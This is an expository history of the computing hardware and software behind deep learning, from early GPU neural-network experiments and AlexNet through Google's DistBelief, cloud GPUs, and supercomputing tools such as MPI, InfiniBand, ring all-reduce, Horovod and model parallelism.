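Larger matrices gave the card more work to do in parallel and slowed the processor disproportionately. The largest network had 76 times as many parameters as the smallest, and it took the card 45 times as long and the processor 252 times as long. A different design connected each neuron to only a small patch of the image. It needed many small matrices instead of a few large ones, and the card's speedup over the processor fell to about 10-fold.

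Raina and colleagues used this second design for a four-layer network with 96 million parameters. They put the training time at about a day, compared with several weeks on the CPU. Similar networks in the papers they surveyed had 1.6 million to 3.8 million parameters.

Raina and colleagues' main programming problem was moving data between the computer's memory and the graphics card's. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices took about 20 milliseconds, most of it spent on transfers. They reported that the arithmetic took 0.5% of that time, but this is too low, since it would require about 20 times the card's peak speed. At peak speed, the arithmetic would take about a tenth of the time, still far less than the transfers. They avoided most transfers by keeping all the parameters on the card throughout training and sending the examples in large batches.

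In *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors*, Scherer and Behnke (2009) reported a larger speedup, of 95 to 115 times. One of their biggest networks took 34 milliseconds per image on a GeForce GTX 285 and 3,752 milliseconds on an Intel Core i7. The comparison favors the card because the program for the Core i7 used only one of its four cores. They also adapted the network to the card, choosing filters of 8 by 8 pixels partly because the 64 numbers in each matched the way the card grouped its threads, and merging two kinds of layer to save memory.

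These papers measured speed, while Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, tested whether speed alone could produce better results. Many researchers believed that ordinary backpropagation did not work well for networks with many layers, and had developed more complicated training methods. Cireşan and colleagues suspected that such networks only needed more training. They trained five networks on MNIST with a GTX 280, using plain backpropagation without convolution or any layer-by-layer preparation. Before each pass through the 60,000 training images, they randomly rotated, stretched and distorted the digits, so the networks were almost never trained on the same image twice.

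Their best network had 12 million parameters and misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, an error rate of 0.35%. The previous record was 0.39%. A difference of four digits could easily be chance, but the simplest method had at least matched much more elaborate ones. Training took 114.5 hours, or almost five days. It would have taken about six months on the processor, because the card ran the network's calculations 40 times as fast. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware might matter more than progress in algorithms. Their result also depended on training with the distorted images, which other researchers had already done with smaller networks.

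The group then wrote a GPU program for convolutional networks. In *Flexible, High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2011), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues reported the best published results on three standard tests. On one of these, a set of photographs of toys called NORB, their error rate was 2.53%, compared with the 8.6% Scherer and Behnke had reported two years earlier.

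### AlexNet

The images in all these tests were small or simple. ImageNet, a database of millions of labeled photographs, was a much harder test. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li started it in 2007. Her team presented it in 2009 (Peddie, 2026, *The History of AI Cuts Through Visual Computing*). In the yearly ImageNet contest, a program had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses per photograph. The top-5 error rate is the share of photographs for which all five guesses are wrong.

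Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton described the network now known as AlexNet in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). It had 60 million parameters and 650,000 neurons, in five convolutional layers followed by three layers in which each neuron connected to every neuron in the previous layer. They trained it on 1.2 million photographs with two GeForce GTX 580 gaming cards.

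Each card had three gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network, so AlexNet kept half the neurons of each layer on each of two cards. Exchanging data between the cards took time, so they did it only at certain layers. Neurons in the third layer and the last three layers received inputs from both cards, while those in the second, fourth and fifth layers received inputs only from their own card. This arrangement lowered the top-5 error rate by 1.2 percentage points compared with a one-card network that had half as many filters, and it took slightly less time to train.

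Training took five to six days, and the network went through all the photographs about 90 times, at 210 to 250 photographs per second. (Dally and colleagues say two weeks, but the figure from the network's designers is more reliable.) In the 2012 contest, the team's top-5 error rate was 15.3%, and the runner-up's was 26.2%. The winning entry averaged the guesses of seven networks. A single network of this design had an error rate of 18.2% on a separate set of test photographs, a rate that would still have won easily.

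Dally and colleagues argue that deep learning had lacked only fast hardware, since the main algorithms dated from the 1980s or earlier and large datasets existed by 2005. These dates overstate the case, because ImageNet was only three years old in 2012 and AlexNet used a new technique called dropout, which switches off random neurons during training to keep the network from memorizing its examples. But Krizhevsky and colleagues agreed that hardware limited them, writing that the size of their network depended mainly on the memory of the GPUs of the time and on how long they were willing to wait for training.

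### What the cards' features were for

The cards in these experiments had features for games and features for science, but none for AI:

| Feature | Original purpose | Use in training neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Many parallel arithmetic units | Games: calculating vertices and pixels | Matrix multiplication |
| Wide connection to memory | Games: reading textures and writing images | Reading parameters and examples |
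| 32-bit decimal numbers | Games: more precise colors and positions | Recording small changes to parameters |
| One type of processor for all shaders | Games: balancing vertex and pixel work | Running general programs |
| Writing anywhere in memory | General computing, mainly science | Updating parameters without drawing passes |
| 64-bit arithmetic and error-correcting memory | Science: accurate, reliable simulations | Little or none |

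The GPU features most important for AI came from games, and they suited neural networks partly by luck. If graphics chips had stayed at the 24-bit precision of ATI's early cards, they could have run neural networks but would have trained them poorly. Scientists contributed mainly by giving NVIDIA a reason to make GPUs easy to program. They also asked for 64-bit arithmetic, but this was more precise than neural networks needed, and Cireşan and colleagues set their record with 32-bit numbers.

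NVIDIA called itself "a visual computing company" in its annual report for the fiscal year in which AlexNet won the ImageNet competition (*NVDA-2013-10K*, 2013). It added its first hardware specifically for deep learning in 2016, according to Dally and colleagues.

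## Web-service data centers become AI training sites, 2000 to 2026

In the summer of 2012, a few months before AlexNet's success, Google researchers presented a much larger network that they had trained on 1,000 ordinary servers. Google had that many servers because it ran web search, email and advertising. Amazon had built similar facilities for online retail, and in 2010 it began renting out GPUs. AI researchers could therefore use buildings, software and electricity supplies that companies had already paid for to run web services. But by 2018, the newest AI chips needed more cooling and faster networks than a typical web data center provided, and companies later designed whole sites around these chips.

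### Cheap machines and MapReduce

Web search needs thousands of machines because its index, the record of which words appear on which pages, is too large for a few. *The Datacenter as a Computer* (Barroso, Hölzle and Ranganathan, 2018) gives the example of 100 billion pages averaging 4 kilobytes each, or about 400 terabytes. The index is about the same size. Each machine searches its own part of the index and returns its best matches, and another server combines them. The machines exchange very little data for each search, so a cheap network is enough.

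Search also had to be cheap to run. *Warehouse-Scale Computing* (Barroso, 2011) links this need to advertising, which brings in most of the revenue of such services. Google chose machines much like personal computers, whose parts were inexpensive because the PC market was so large. By 2003 it had clusters of more than 15,000 of them and relied on software rather than expensive hardware to keep the service running, according to *Web Search for a Planet* (Barroso, Dean and Hölzle, 2003).

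In large clusters of cheap machines, some machines fail often. *The Datacenter as a Computer* cites reports of 1.2 to 16 restarts per server per year, or 3 to 44 a day in a cluster of 1,000 servers. *MapReduce* (Dean and Ghemawat, 2004) describes Google's software of the same name, which handles these failures automatically. To count how often each word appears in a large collection of documents, a programmer writes two short functions. The "map" function goes through a document and outputs each word with the number 1, and the "reduce" function adds up the numbers for each word. A master program divides the documents among the machines and regularly checks that each machine responds. If one doesn't, the master gives its work to another.

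Slow machines can also delay a job, since it isn't finished until its last task is. Near the end of a job, the master starts second copies of the remaining tasks and accepts whichever copy finishes first. Without these backups, a large sorting job took 44% longer. Hadoop later gave programmers outside Google a free version of MapReduce. Google's Borg, the forerunner of the publicly available Kubernetes, assigned many kinds of work to the machines in a cluster.

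### Power, cooling, fiber and staff

Barroso and Hölzle argued that engineers should treat a whole web-service data center as one "warehouse-scale computer," because a program such as Gmail runs on hundreds or thousands of servers at once. A single company owns these nearly identical servers and manages them together, whereas an ordinary data center houses many unrelated programs on different equipment, often for different companies.

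High-voltage power arrives at a data center's substation, and batteries keep the servers running for the 10 to 15 seconds that diesel generators need to start. By 2018 some buildings could supply more than 100 megawatts to their computers. Cooling had also become much more efficient. A 2006 study estimated that 85% of data centers drew more than three times as much power as their computing equipment used, but Google had since reduced its total to about 1.1 times what its computing equipment used.

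Google connected its clusters and buildings with its own high-capacity network, and as a rule of thumb set aside a tenth of each cluster's internal bandwidth for outside traffic. Experienced staff also mattered. Barroso and colleagues cite an Uptime Institute finding that human error, including poor decisions about staffing and training, causes over 70% of data center outages. A company that already had the buildings, network and staff could add AI hardware without first finding land, a grid connection and people to run the site.

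### DistBelief and asynchronous training

Google's researchers wanted to train neural networks that did not fit on a GPU, which typically had less than 6 gigabytes of memory. *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks* (Dean, Corrado and colleagues, 2012) describes DistBelief, the software they wrote to train such networks on Google's ordinary servers. They had considered MapReduce, but it was poorly suited to training because training repeats many short steps that each depend on the last.

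DistBelief splits a network among several machines, each of which handles some of the neurons. It also runs several copies of the network on different parts of the training data. The copies share their parameters through parameter servers, machines that store the current values. Each copy repeats three steps:

1. It fetches the latest parameters from the parameter servers.
2. It processes a small batch of examples and works out how each parameter should change.
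3. It sends these changes to the parameter servers, which apply them immediately.

This is called asynchronous training because no copy waits for the others. Suppose one copy fetches a parameter with the value 0.50 and calculates that it should fall by 0.02. Before the server applies that change, another copy lowers the parameter to 0.49. The server still subtracts 0.02 and stores 0.47, even though the change was calculated for 0.50. Dean and colleagues had little theory to show that such errors were harmless, but training worked very well in practice.

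Two precautions helped. They started with a single copy and added the rest later, and they used a method called Adagrad to choose the size of each change. Adagrad multiplies a parameter's current gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to that parameter, by

η = γ / √(g₁² + g₂² + … + g<sub>K</sub>²).

Here γ is a constant and g₁ to g<sub>K</sub> are the parameter's gradients so far, including the current one. If the gradients are 3 and 4, η is γ/5. Parameters that have had large gradients therefore change less in response to a given new gradient. Each parameter server can do this calculation without data from the others.

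Asynchronous training suited Google's data centers because their machines were unreliable and often shared with other programs. A failed or slow machine delays only its own copy of the model, whereas in synchronous training it delays every copy because they must all finish each step together. At the restart rates above, a three-day run on 1,000 servers would include roughly 10 to 130 restarts.

It also put less load on the network. A billion parameters at 4 bytes each would take 32 seconds to send over a one-gigabit-per-second link, the faster of the two speeds in the 2004 MapReduce clusters. If 169 machines split the parameters equally, each needs only 24 megabytes, which takes about 0.2 seconds to send. Copies of the model can save more bandwidth by contacting the parameter servers only every few steps.

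Extra machines brought diminishing returns. A speech-recognition network with 42 million parameters trained only 2.2 times as fast on eight machines as on one, and adding more machines slowed training. An image network with 1.7 billion parameters ran more than 12 times as fast on 81 machines as on one. Using many copies of the speech network, DistBelief reached the same accuracy as a GPU in less than a tenth of the time, but it used a large cluster and the comparison was with a single GPU. *Google DistBelief paper* (2017), a blog review, calls DistBelief's performance long surpassed and notes that it could not train on multiple GPUs, although parameter servers were still popular.

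### What 16,000 cores learned

*Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2012) used DistBelief to test whether a network could learn to detect faces from unlabeled images. The training data also came from a web service, YouTube. The researchers took one frame from each of 10 million videos and reduced it to 200 by 200 pixels.

The network had 1 billion adjustable connection strengths, or parameters, while other large networks of the time had around 10 million. It learned by encoding each image and trying to reconstruct it from the code. Each neuron received input from only a small region of the layer below, which limited the traffic between machines. Le and colleagues ran five copies of the network, each on 169 machines, and divided the parameters into 256 parts on the parameter servers. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with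 16,000 processor cores.

They then looked for single neurons that responded to particular kinds of object. The table shows how often the best neuron correctly distinguished such images from others:

| Object | Always answering "no" | Best simple filter | Best neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human faces | 64.8% | 74.0% | 81.7% |
| Human bodies | 64.8% | 68.1% | 76.8% |
| Cat faces | 64.8% | 67.8% | 74.6% |

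These figures somewhat overstate the neuron's accuracy, because Le and colleagues chose the best neuron using the same test images they measured it on. But the neuron had clearly learned from the faces in the videos. When the researchers removed images with detectable faces from the training data, its accuracy fell to 72.5%, no better than a simple filter.

They also trained the network to sort ImageNet photographs into about 20,000 categories, using 2,000 machines for a week. It was right 15.8% of the time, compared with 9.3% for the best previous method. Without the earlier training on unlabeled images, it still reached 13.6%, so about two-thirds of the improvement did not depend on that training.

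*Large Scale Deep Learning at Google*, a post by a Google employee on the blog Educating Silicon, concluded the week the paper was presented that computing power had become the main limit on machine learning. The post argued that for the previous twenty years, researchers would not have known what to do with a much faster machine. The experiment supported this view, but ordinary servers were an expensive source of computing power. AlexNet soon did very well with two gaming cards, and in 2013 Coates and others trained a network as large as Google's on a few machines with GPUs.

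### Rented GPUs and cloud profits

Researchers without a data center could rent servers in one. In November 2010 Amazon offered servers with two NVIDIA Tesla M2050 GPUs each, the same model as in the Tianhe-1A supercomputer. *Expanding the Cloud* (2010), the announcement on All Things Distributed, the blog of Amazon's Werner Vogels, put the price of eight such servers at about $17 an hour. Together they could perform 8 trillion 64-bit operations per second. At that price, renting one server for six days, about as long as AlexNet's training took, would have cost roughly $300. A good gaming card could be bought for about that much, so renting made most sense for people who needed many GPUs for a short time.

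Amazon designed a service for scientific and commercial computing, and its early customers worked in life sciences, finance, oil and gas, film and graphics. They wanted fast links between servers, and Amazon gave them a 10-gigabit-per-second network on which all the servers could communicate at full speed. AI users later benefited from the same service.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and the next year announced a supercomputer exclusively for training OpenAI's models, with 10,000 GPUs and more than 285,000 processor cores, according to ITPro's *Microsoft, in collaboration with OpenAI, unveils AI supercomputer* (2020). Microsoft hosted the machine in Azure, its cloud service.

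Profits from older businesses made such spending easy to afford. Microsoft's operating profit was about $43 billion in its 2019 fiscal year, and its investment in OpenAI was little more than 2% of that. Amazon's cloud business earned $13.5 billion in 2020, 59% of the company's operating profit. Google's parent company, which paid for DistBelief and the TPU, still got about 80% of its revenue from advertising that year. Company accounts don't show which profits paid for which AI project, but AI products brought in far too little to cover the cost.

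### Where the web design fell short

The network was the first problem. Barroso and colleagues report that synchronous training produced better models than asynchronous training. But synchronous training requires the chips to combine their results at every step, so the slowest chip or message delays all the others. Web data centers had saved money on these connections. In a typical rack, 40 servers might each have a 40-gigabit-per-second link to a shared switch, with only eight links of that speed from the switch to the rest of the building. If every server sends data out of the rack at once, each gets 8 gigabits per second. Microsoft's 2020 machine had 400 gigabits per second for each GPU server, 50 times as much.

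Google gave its second-generation TPUs a separate high-speed network so that four racks could train one model together. The third generation, in 2018, was the first AI hardware in Google's data centers to need liquid cooling. Barroso and colleagues considered air cooling impractical for chips above 200 to 250 watts. Engineers have since used larger heat sinks and stronger fans to air-cool chips well above that range, including NVIDIA's 700-watt H100 in many servers. Air-cooled racks have to hold fewer of these chips, however, which makes the connections between them longer.

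NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, a common system in AI data centers in 2025, packs 72 GPUs into one rack and needs liquid cooling. The table compares it with a web data center of the kind Barroso and colleagues describe:

| | Web data center, about 2018 | AI site with GB200 racks, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Power per rack | About 6 kilowatts on a traditional circuit; tens of kilowatts for the densest racks | About 120 kilowatts |
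| Cooling | Mostly air | Liquid piped to the main chips |
| Links within a rack | 40 to 100 gigabits per second per server | About 7,200 gigabits per second per GPU in each direction |
| Links between racks | Commonly a quarter to a tenth of the servers' combined speed | Typically 400 gigabits per second or more per GPU, with little or no reduction when all are busy |

Raised-floor air cooling becomes much more expensive above 150 to 200 watts per square foot. At that density, a single 120-kilowatt rack would need 600 to 800 square feet of floor. An owner can convert an older hall but must install liquid-cooling pipes and heavier power cables and replace much of the network.

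Several of the largest current sites were built for AI from the start, including the Stargate campus that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, and Project Rainier in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic. Project Rainier opened with air-cooled Trainium2 chips. xAI instead put its Colossus computer in a disused appliance factory in Memphis, and some operators have converted cryptocurrency mines.

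Limits on these specialized sites would directly affect few web services. Limiting AI would be harder in the older cloud data centers, where customers can rent the same GPUs for language models or oil-field simulations.

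## Supercomputing methods enter deep learning, 2013 to 2020

In 2013, researchers at Stanford University and NVIDIA used three computers with gaming cards to train a network as large as the one Google had trained on 16,000 processor cores. They relied on software and network equipment developed for supercomputers. Governments had paid for much of this technology, including libraries of fast matrix routines, a standard way for processors to exchange data, and some of the first clusters with fast links. AI companies adapted these tools, and by 2020 they could train one model on hundreds or thousands of GPUs.

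### From BLAS to cuDNN

Scientific programs spend much of their time on a few simple operations, such as multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. In the early 1970s, programmers often wrote their own code for these operations. *Basic Linear Algebra Subprograms for FORTRAN Usage* (1979), by Lawson, Hanson and colleagues, proposed standard names and inputs for 38 such routines. A program that used them could run on any computer, and it ran faster if someone had written the routines in that machine's own low-level language. Lawson and colleagues supplied such versions for four computers. The group, from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, Sandia Laboratories and the University of Texas, developed the library, called BLAS, as volunteers between 1973 and 1977.

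The original BLAS did not include matrix multiplication, because its designers accepted only operations that need a single loop. UT Austin's *The Basic Linear Algebra Subprograms* dates the routines for whole matrices to the 1980s. Programmers could save more time with these routines, because matrix multiplication uses each number many times. Netlib, the site that distributes BLAS, acknowledges grants from the US National Science Foundation and Department of Energy.

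NVIDIA wrote cuBLAS, its own version of BLAS, for its GPUs. It covered the ordinary layers of a neural network but not convolutional layers, which slide small filters across an image. Each deep learning program had its own GPU code for convolutions, and programmers had to retune it for each new generation of chips. NVIDIA released the cuDNN library to solve this problem. *cuDNN* (Chetlur, Woolley and colleagues, 2014) describes the library as "similar in intent to BLAS."

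The library treats a convolution as a matrix multiplication, as Chellapilla, Puri and Simard had done in 2006. Suppose an image has 3 by 3 pixels with three color values each, and a layer has two filters that each cover 2 by 2 pixels. Each filter has 12 parameters and fits over the image in four positions. The calculation has three steps:

1. Write the parameters of each filter as a row, which gives a matrix of 2 rows and 12 columns.
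2. For each position, write the 12 image values under the filter as a column, which gives a matrix of 12 rows and 4 columns.
3. Multiply the two matrices. The result has 2 rows and 4 columns, and each of its eight entries is the output of one filter at one position.

The middle pixel lies under the filter in all four positions, so its values appear in all four columns, and the image's 27 numbers become 48. The copies take up far more space in a realistic layer. One layer in Chetlur and colleagues' tests processed 128 images of 64 by 64 positions, with 96 values at each position and filters of 9 by 9. At 4 bytes per number, the images take up about 0.2 gigabytes and the enlarged matrix 12.5 gigabytes, roughly all the memory of the Tesla K40 GPU they used. cuDNN avoids storing the whole matrix by assembling one small block at a time in the fast memory on the chip. It fetches the next block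 while the arithmetic units work on the current one.

Adding cuDNN to Caffe, a popular deep learning program, made a standard model 36% faster, though a rival program by Krizhevsky was still faster than cuDNN on some tests. cuDNN also let researchers change GPUs without rewriting their code, which was a more lasting benefit. The same routines reached 23–35% of peak speed on the K40 and 30–51% on the GeForce GTX 980, a gaming card from the next generation.

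### Message passing and fast networks

A supercomputer usually consists of many computers with separate memories, so a program that runs on all of them has to send data between them. Manufacturers originally had their own languages for this. Ewing Lusk, a computer scientist at Argonne National Laboratory, recalled that a program for an Alliant machine had to be completely changed to run on an Encore machine with a similar design.

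Work on a common standard, the Message Passing Interface (MPI), began at a workshop in Williamsburg, Virginia, in 1992. About 60 people from 40 organizations took part, according to the MPI Forum's *Background of MPI-1.0*. They completed the first version in 1994. The MPI Forum lists ARPA (the US defense research agency), the National Science Foundation and the European Commission among its funders. MPI has commands for sending data from one process to another, and collective operations that involve many processes. One of these, all-reduce, adds up numbers held by many processors and gives every processor the total. A simulation can use it to calculate the total energy of a system whose parts are on different machines.

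MPI programs also needed fast links. On an ordinary network, a computer's main processor handles each message and may copy the data several times. Remote direct memory access (RDMA) lets one computer's network card read or write another computer's memory directly. InfiniBand is a type of network designed for RDMA. The InfiniBand Trade Association's *About InfiniBand* lists shorter delays and less work for the processor as RDMA's main advantages.

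Universities and government laboratories helped bring InfiniBand into supercomputing. According to NVIDIA's *How RDMA Became the Fuel for Fast Networks*, D.K. Panda of Ohio State University met in 2001 with an executive of Mellanox, a new company that made InfiniBand chips. Panda's students got MPI running on the chips in return for a few network cards, pizza and cola. *HPC InfiniBand Requirements* (Leininger, Poole and Yates, 2006) reports that Sandia also funded early work on MPI over InfiniBand. The US weapons laboratories were also early customers. Los Alamos had a 128-node InfiniBand cluster by 2002, and Sandia had one with 4,480 nodes by 2005.

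### Google's network on three machines

*Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (Coates, Huval and colleagues, 2013) describes a cluster that combined supercomputing tools with gaming cards. COTS HPC stands for "commercial off-the-shelf high-performance computing." The cluster had 16 servers, each with four GeForce GTX 680 cards, connected by InfiniBand at 56 gigabits per second. It used a version of MPI from Panda's group that could send data directly from one GPU to another.

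They explained their choice of network hardware with a calculation. If every GPU holds a copy of a neural network with 250 million parameters, each GPU has to send a gigabyte of gradients at every training step. This takes at least 8 seconds over ordinary Ethernet, whereas the GPU needs only milliseconds to process each image. InfiniBand would cut the time to about 0.14 seconds, but one of their GPUs could not hold a copy of a billion-parameter neural network and still have enough free memory to train it.

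Coates and colleagues therefore divided the network among the GPUs. Each GPU handled one region of the image and the neurons that responded to it, and all the GPUs worked on the same batch. Neurons near the edge of a region also needed values from the neighboring GPU, so the GPUs exchanged these border values before calculating each layer. Weather models divide a map among processors in much the same way. Exchanging border values moved much less data than exchanging a full set of gradients, but the GPUs had to wait for them several times per step, so the connections between GPUs needed short delays as well as high capacity.

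Their first program was also slow at arithmetic, reaching only 300 billion FLOP/s on cards capable of more than a trillion, because each neuron received input from a different small patch of the image. They changed the network so that blocks of neurons shared the same patch, which turned the calculation into a series of ordinary matrix multiplications. Using code modeled on a GPU version of BLAS from the University of Tennessee, they ran the main calculations at 700 to 890 billion FLOP/s.

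Three machines could train a network with a billion parameters in a couple of days. Sixteen machines trained one with 11.2 billion parameters in about three days, while Google's largest network had 1.7 billion. Coates and colleagues also repeated Google's search for neurons that detect particular objects, again using YouTube images. The best face neuron in a 1.8-billion-parameter network was right 88.2% of the time, compared with 81.7% for Google's. The 11.2-billion-parameter network did worse than the smaller one on faces, bodies and cats, and Coates and colleagues concluded that such large networks might need new algorithms.

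The experiment does not show how much of the saving was due to InfiniBand, because Coates and colleagues reported no comparison run over Ethernet. The GPUs alone would have replaced many ordinary servers. InfiniBand probably mattered most for the 16-machine system, which had to coordinate 64 GPUs. Even with InfiniBand, small neural networks gained little from extra GPUs because each GPU had too little arithmetic to do between messages.

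Coates and Bryan Catanzaro, a co-author from NVIDIA, then took the approach to the Chinese web company Baidu. According to The Next Platform, their team there had a working speech recognition system within a few months.

### Ring all-reduce

Many speech and image models did fit on one GPU, so engineers could use a simpler method called data parallelism. Each GPU holds a complete copy of the model and processes different examples. At the end of each step, the GPUs average their gradients and make the same change to every copy.

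Google's DistBelief had avoided this kind of synchronized training, partly because of slow networks. *Scaling Deep Learning on GPU and Knights Landing clusters* (2017) points out that supercomputer clusters had faster networks. But engineers still needed an efficient way to combine the gradients. If 64 GPUs each send 2 gigabytes to a single parameter server, the server receives 128 gigabytes, which takes more than 100 seconds at 10 gigabits per second. Sending the results back takes just as long.

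Ring all-reduce divides this work equally among the GPUs. Each GPU, or worker, splits its gradients into as many pieces as there are workers and sends data only to the next worker in a ring. In the example below, workers A, B and C have three gradients each. A sends to B, B to C, and C to A. Bold type marks the number that has just changed.

| | Worker A | Worker B | Worker C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 7, 8, 9 |
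| After round 1 | 1, 2, **12** | **5**, 5, 6 | 7, **13**, 9 |
| After round 2 | 1, **15**, 12 | 5, 5, **18** | **12**, 13, 9 |
| After round 3 | **12**, 15, 12 | 5, **15**, 18 | 12, 13, **18** |
| After round 4 | 12, 15, **18** | **12**, 15, 18 | 12, **15**, 18 |

In round 1, A sends its first number to B, B sends its second to C, and C sends its third to A. Each worker adds the number it receives to its own. In round 2, the workers pass on these partial sums and add again, which leaves each worker with one complete total. In rounds 3 and 4, they pass the totals around the ring, and each worker replaces its old number with the total it receives. Dividing the totals by three gives the average gradients.

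With N workers, each stage takes N − 1 rounds, and each worker sends 1/N of its data per round. If the gradients take up S bytes, each worker sends

2 × (N − 1)/N × S bytes.

For a model with a billion parameters stored at 16 bits, S is 2 gigabytes. With 64 workers, each sends 2 × 63/64 × 2 gigabytes, or about 3.9 gigabytes. Sending that much takes about 3 seconds at 10 gigabits per second and 0.08 seconds at 400. If the arithmetic for a training step takes one second and has to finish before the exchange starts, the GPUs are idle for about three-quarters of the time on the slower network and 7% on the faster one. Adding workers hardly changes the amount each one sends, which stays below 4 gigabytes even with thousands.

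Patarasuk and Yuan described this method in 2009 in *Bandwidth Optimal All-reduce Algorithms for Clusters of Workstations*, with funding from the National Science Foundation. They combined existing ideas from MPI research. Rabenseifner (2004), for example, had already split all-reduce into a stage that adds up the pieces and a stage that distributes the totals. Patarasuk and Yuan also proved that no method can use less communication if the workers do not compress the data. Adding up one number from each of N workers and giving all of them the total takes at least 2(N − 1) messages. For a long list of numbers, dividing these messages equally among the workers gives the formula above.

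The ring's disadvantage is that it needs many rounds, and each message has a small delay whatever its size. With 64 workers there are 126 rounds. In tests on a publicly funded cluster with 128 processors, the ring was slower than the usual method for small amounts of data and faster above 256 kilobytes. Gradients of 2 gigabytes are about 8,000 times larger than that.

### Baidu, Horovod and NCCL

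Baidu released ring all-reduce software for deep learning in early 2017. *Baidu Releases Fast Allreduce Library for Deep Learning* (insideHPC, 2017) describes the method as well known in high-performance computing but underused in deep learning. Baidu had trained networks 31 times as fast on 40 GPUs as on one, or 78% of the ideal speedup. The software used MPI's ordinary send and receive commands, according to the Japanese AI company Preferred Networks.

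Engineers at Uber had a similar problem with TensorFlow, Google's deep learning software, which used parameter servers. When they trained on 128 GPUs, communication wasted about half of the computing power. They developed a program called Horovod from Baidu's code (Sergeev and Del Balso, 2018). Users had to add only a few lines to an existing TensorFlow program, and Horovod used MPI to start copies of that program on different machines. With Horovod, two image-recognition models reached 88% of the ideal speed on 128 GPUs. Horovod also combined many small sets of gradients into one message, which made training up to 65% faster for some models on an ordinary network.

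In their tests, the same two models ran only 3–4% faster with RDMA than with ordinary 25-gigabit Ethernet. A third model, VGG-16, ran 30% faster because it has many more parameters for the amount of arithmetic it needs. Expensive supercomputer links therefore helped many models only slightly in 2017, but they helped more when a model had more gradients to send.

Horovod replaced Baidu's gradient-exchange code with NCCL, NVIDIA's library of collective operations for GPUs. NVIDIA had presented NCCL at a supercomputing conference in 2015, and the library's second version worked across several machines. In 2019 NVIDIA added a tree-shaped communication pattern for very large clusters, where a ring would need too many rounds.

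Using more GPUs usually means processing a larger batch at each step, which can make the trained model less accurate however fast the GPUs communicate. Facebook researchers compensated by adjusting the size of the parameter changes, and trained a standard image model in an hour on 256 GPUs. *Highly Scalable Deep Learning Training System with Mixed-Precision* (2018) described a system that used further adjustments to train with batches of about 64,000 images. The system trained AlexNet in four minutes, compared with five to six days in 2012.

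### Models too large for one GPU

Data parallelism requires a complete copy of the model on each GPU, and language models soon became too large for this. OpenAI's GPT-3, announced in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, which take up 350 gigabytes at 16 bits each. A V100 GPU had at most 32 gigabytes of memory. *Towards a Scalable and Distributed Infrastructure for Deep Learning Applications* (2020) lists as a limitation of Horovod that it could not split a model's computation across devices in the ways such models needed.

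Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices across GPUs. NVIDIA's Megatron-LM software (2019) uses it for pairs of matrix multiplications. Each GPU holds some columns of the first matrix and the matching rows of the second, so it can do its share of both multiplications without data from the other GPUs. An all-reduce then adds up the GPUs' partial results.

Tensor parallelism takes much more communication than data parallelism. Suppose eight GPUs share a model with 72 layers and process 8,192 tokens at a time, with 3,072 numbers per token. At 16 bits per number, one set of results takes up 50 megabytes, and each GPU sends 88 megabytes to combine its results with those of the other GPUs. Megatron-LM does this four times per layer in each training step, for a total of about 25 gigabytes per GPU. At 400 gigabits per second the transfers would take half a second, so engineers usually keep tensor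 parallelism within one server, where NVIDIA's NVLink connections are several times faster.

Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a group of consecutive layers. Each GPU sends only its results to the next one, so much less data crosses the network. But if the whole batch moves through four GPUs in sequence, three are always idle. Google's GPipe (2018) splits the batch into smaller parts, so that the first GPU can start on the second part while the next GPU works on the first. With K GPUs and M parts of equal size, each GPU is idle for (K − 1)/(M + K − 1) of the time. For four GPUs, that is 75% with one part and 20% with twelve.

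Engineers can combine these methods with data parallelism. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100 GPUs in a Microsoft cluster with fast links, dividing both individual matrices and groups of layers among the GPUs. Microsoft's ZeRO software (2019) takes another approach, using the two stages of all-reduce separately. Each GPU permanently stores only part of the data structures used in training, such as the gradients, and the GPUs exchange parts as needed.

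### NVIDIA buys Mellanox

In March 2019 NVIDIA agreed to buy Mellanox. The news report *Nvidia buys Israeli chipmaker Mellanox for $6.9 bn* (2019) describes the purchase as an expansion in high-performance computing, and the companies also mentioned cloud computing and AI. More than half of the world's fastest supercomputers used Mellanox's InfiniBand or Ethernet products, according to the press release *NVIDIA to Acquire Mellanox for $6.9 Billion* on MCADCafe. Many large web companies also used them in their data centers.

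NVIDIA closed its $7 billion acquisition of Mellanox in April 2020, after a delay in getting approval from regulators, including China's (Smith, 2020, *NVIDIA Closes Mellanox Acquisition, Adds High-Speed Networking to Tech Portfolio*). NVIDIA could now design GPUs, the links between them and communication software together. Scientists and AI companies continued to use the same InfiniBand equipment, so restrictions on its sale could affect both.

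### What deep learning did not need

Deep learning did not need the 64-bit precision of many scientific programs. Small rounding errors can build up in a long simulation until they spoil the result, but a gradient calculated from a random batch of examples is already an estimate, and rounding usually adds little to its error. BLAS had always offered both precisions, in routines whose names begin with S for single (32 bits) or D for double (64 bits), and Coates and colleagues compared their code with the S version of matrix multiplication.

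By 2018 many engineers were using 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones for most of the arithmetic. In theory this doubles the speed of a GPU with suitable hardware, and it halves the data to send. In the example with 64 workers, exchanging gradients at 10 gigabits per second would take about 3 seconds with 16-bit numbers and 13 seconds with 64-bit numbers. Programs generally kept a 32-bit copy of the parameters to record very small changes. NVIDIA later gave less space to 64-bit arithmetic on its AI chips.

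Training also tolerates the small differences that come from adding numbers in a different order. Computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). Ring all-reduce adds different pieces in different orders, which Patarasuk and Yuan listed as a possible problem for MPI users. Every worker still receives the same totals, so the copies of the neural network stay identical.

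MPI became less important as NCCL took over communication between GPUs. Coates and colleagues had already found message passing cumbersome for deep learning, and wrote software that hid most of it from the rest of their program. Horovod's users could likewise train on many machines without writing MPI commands.

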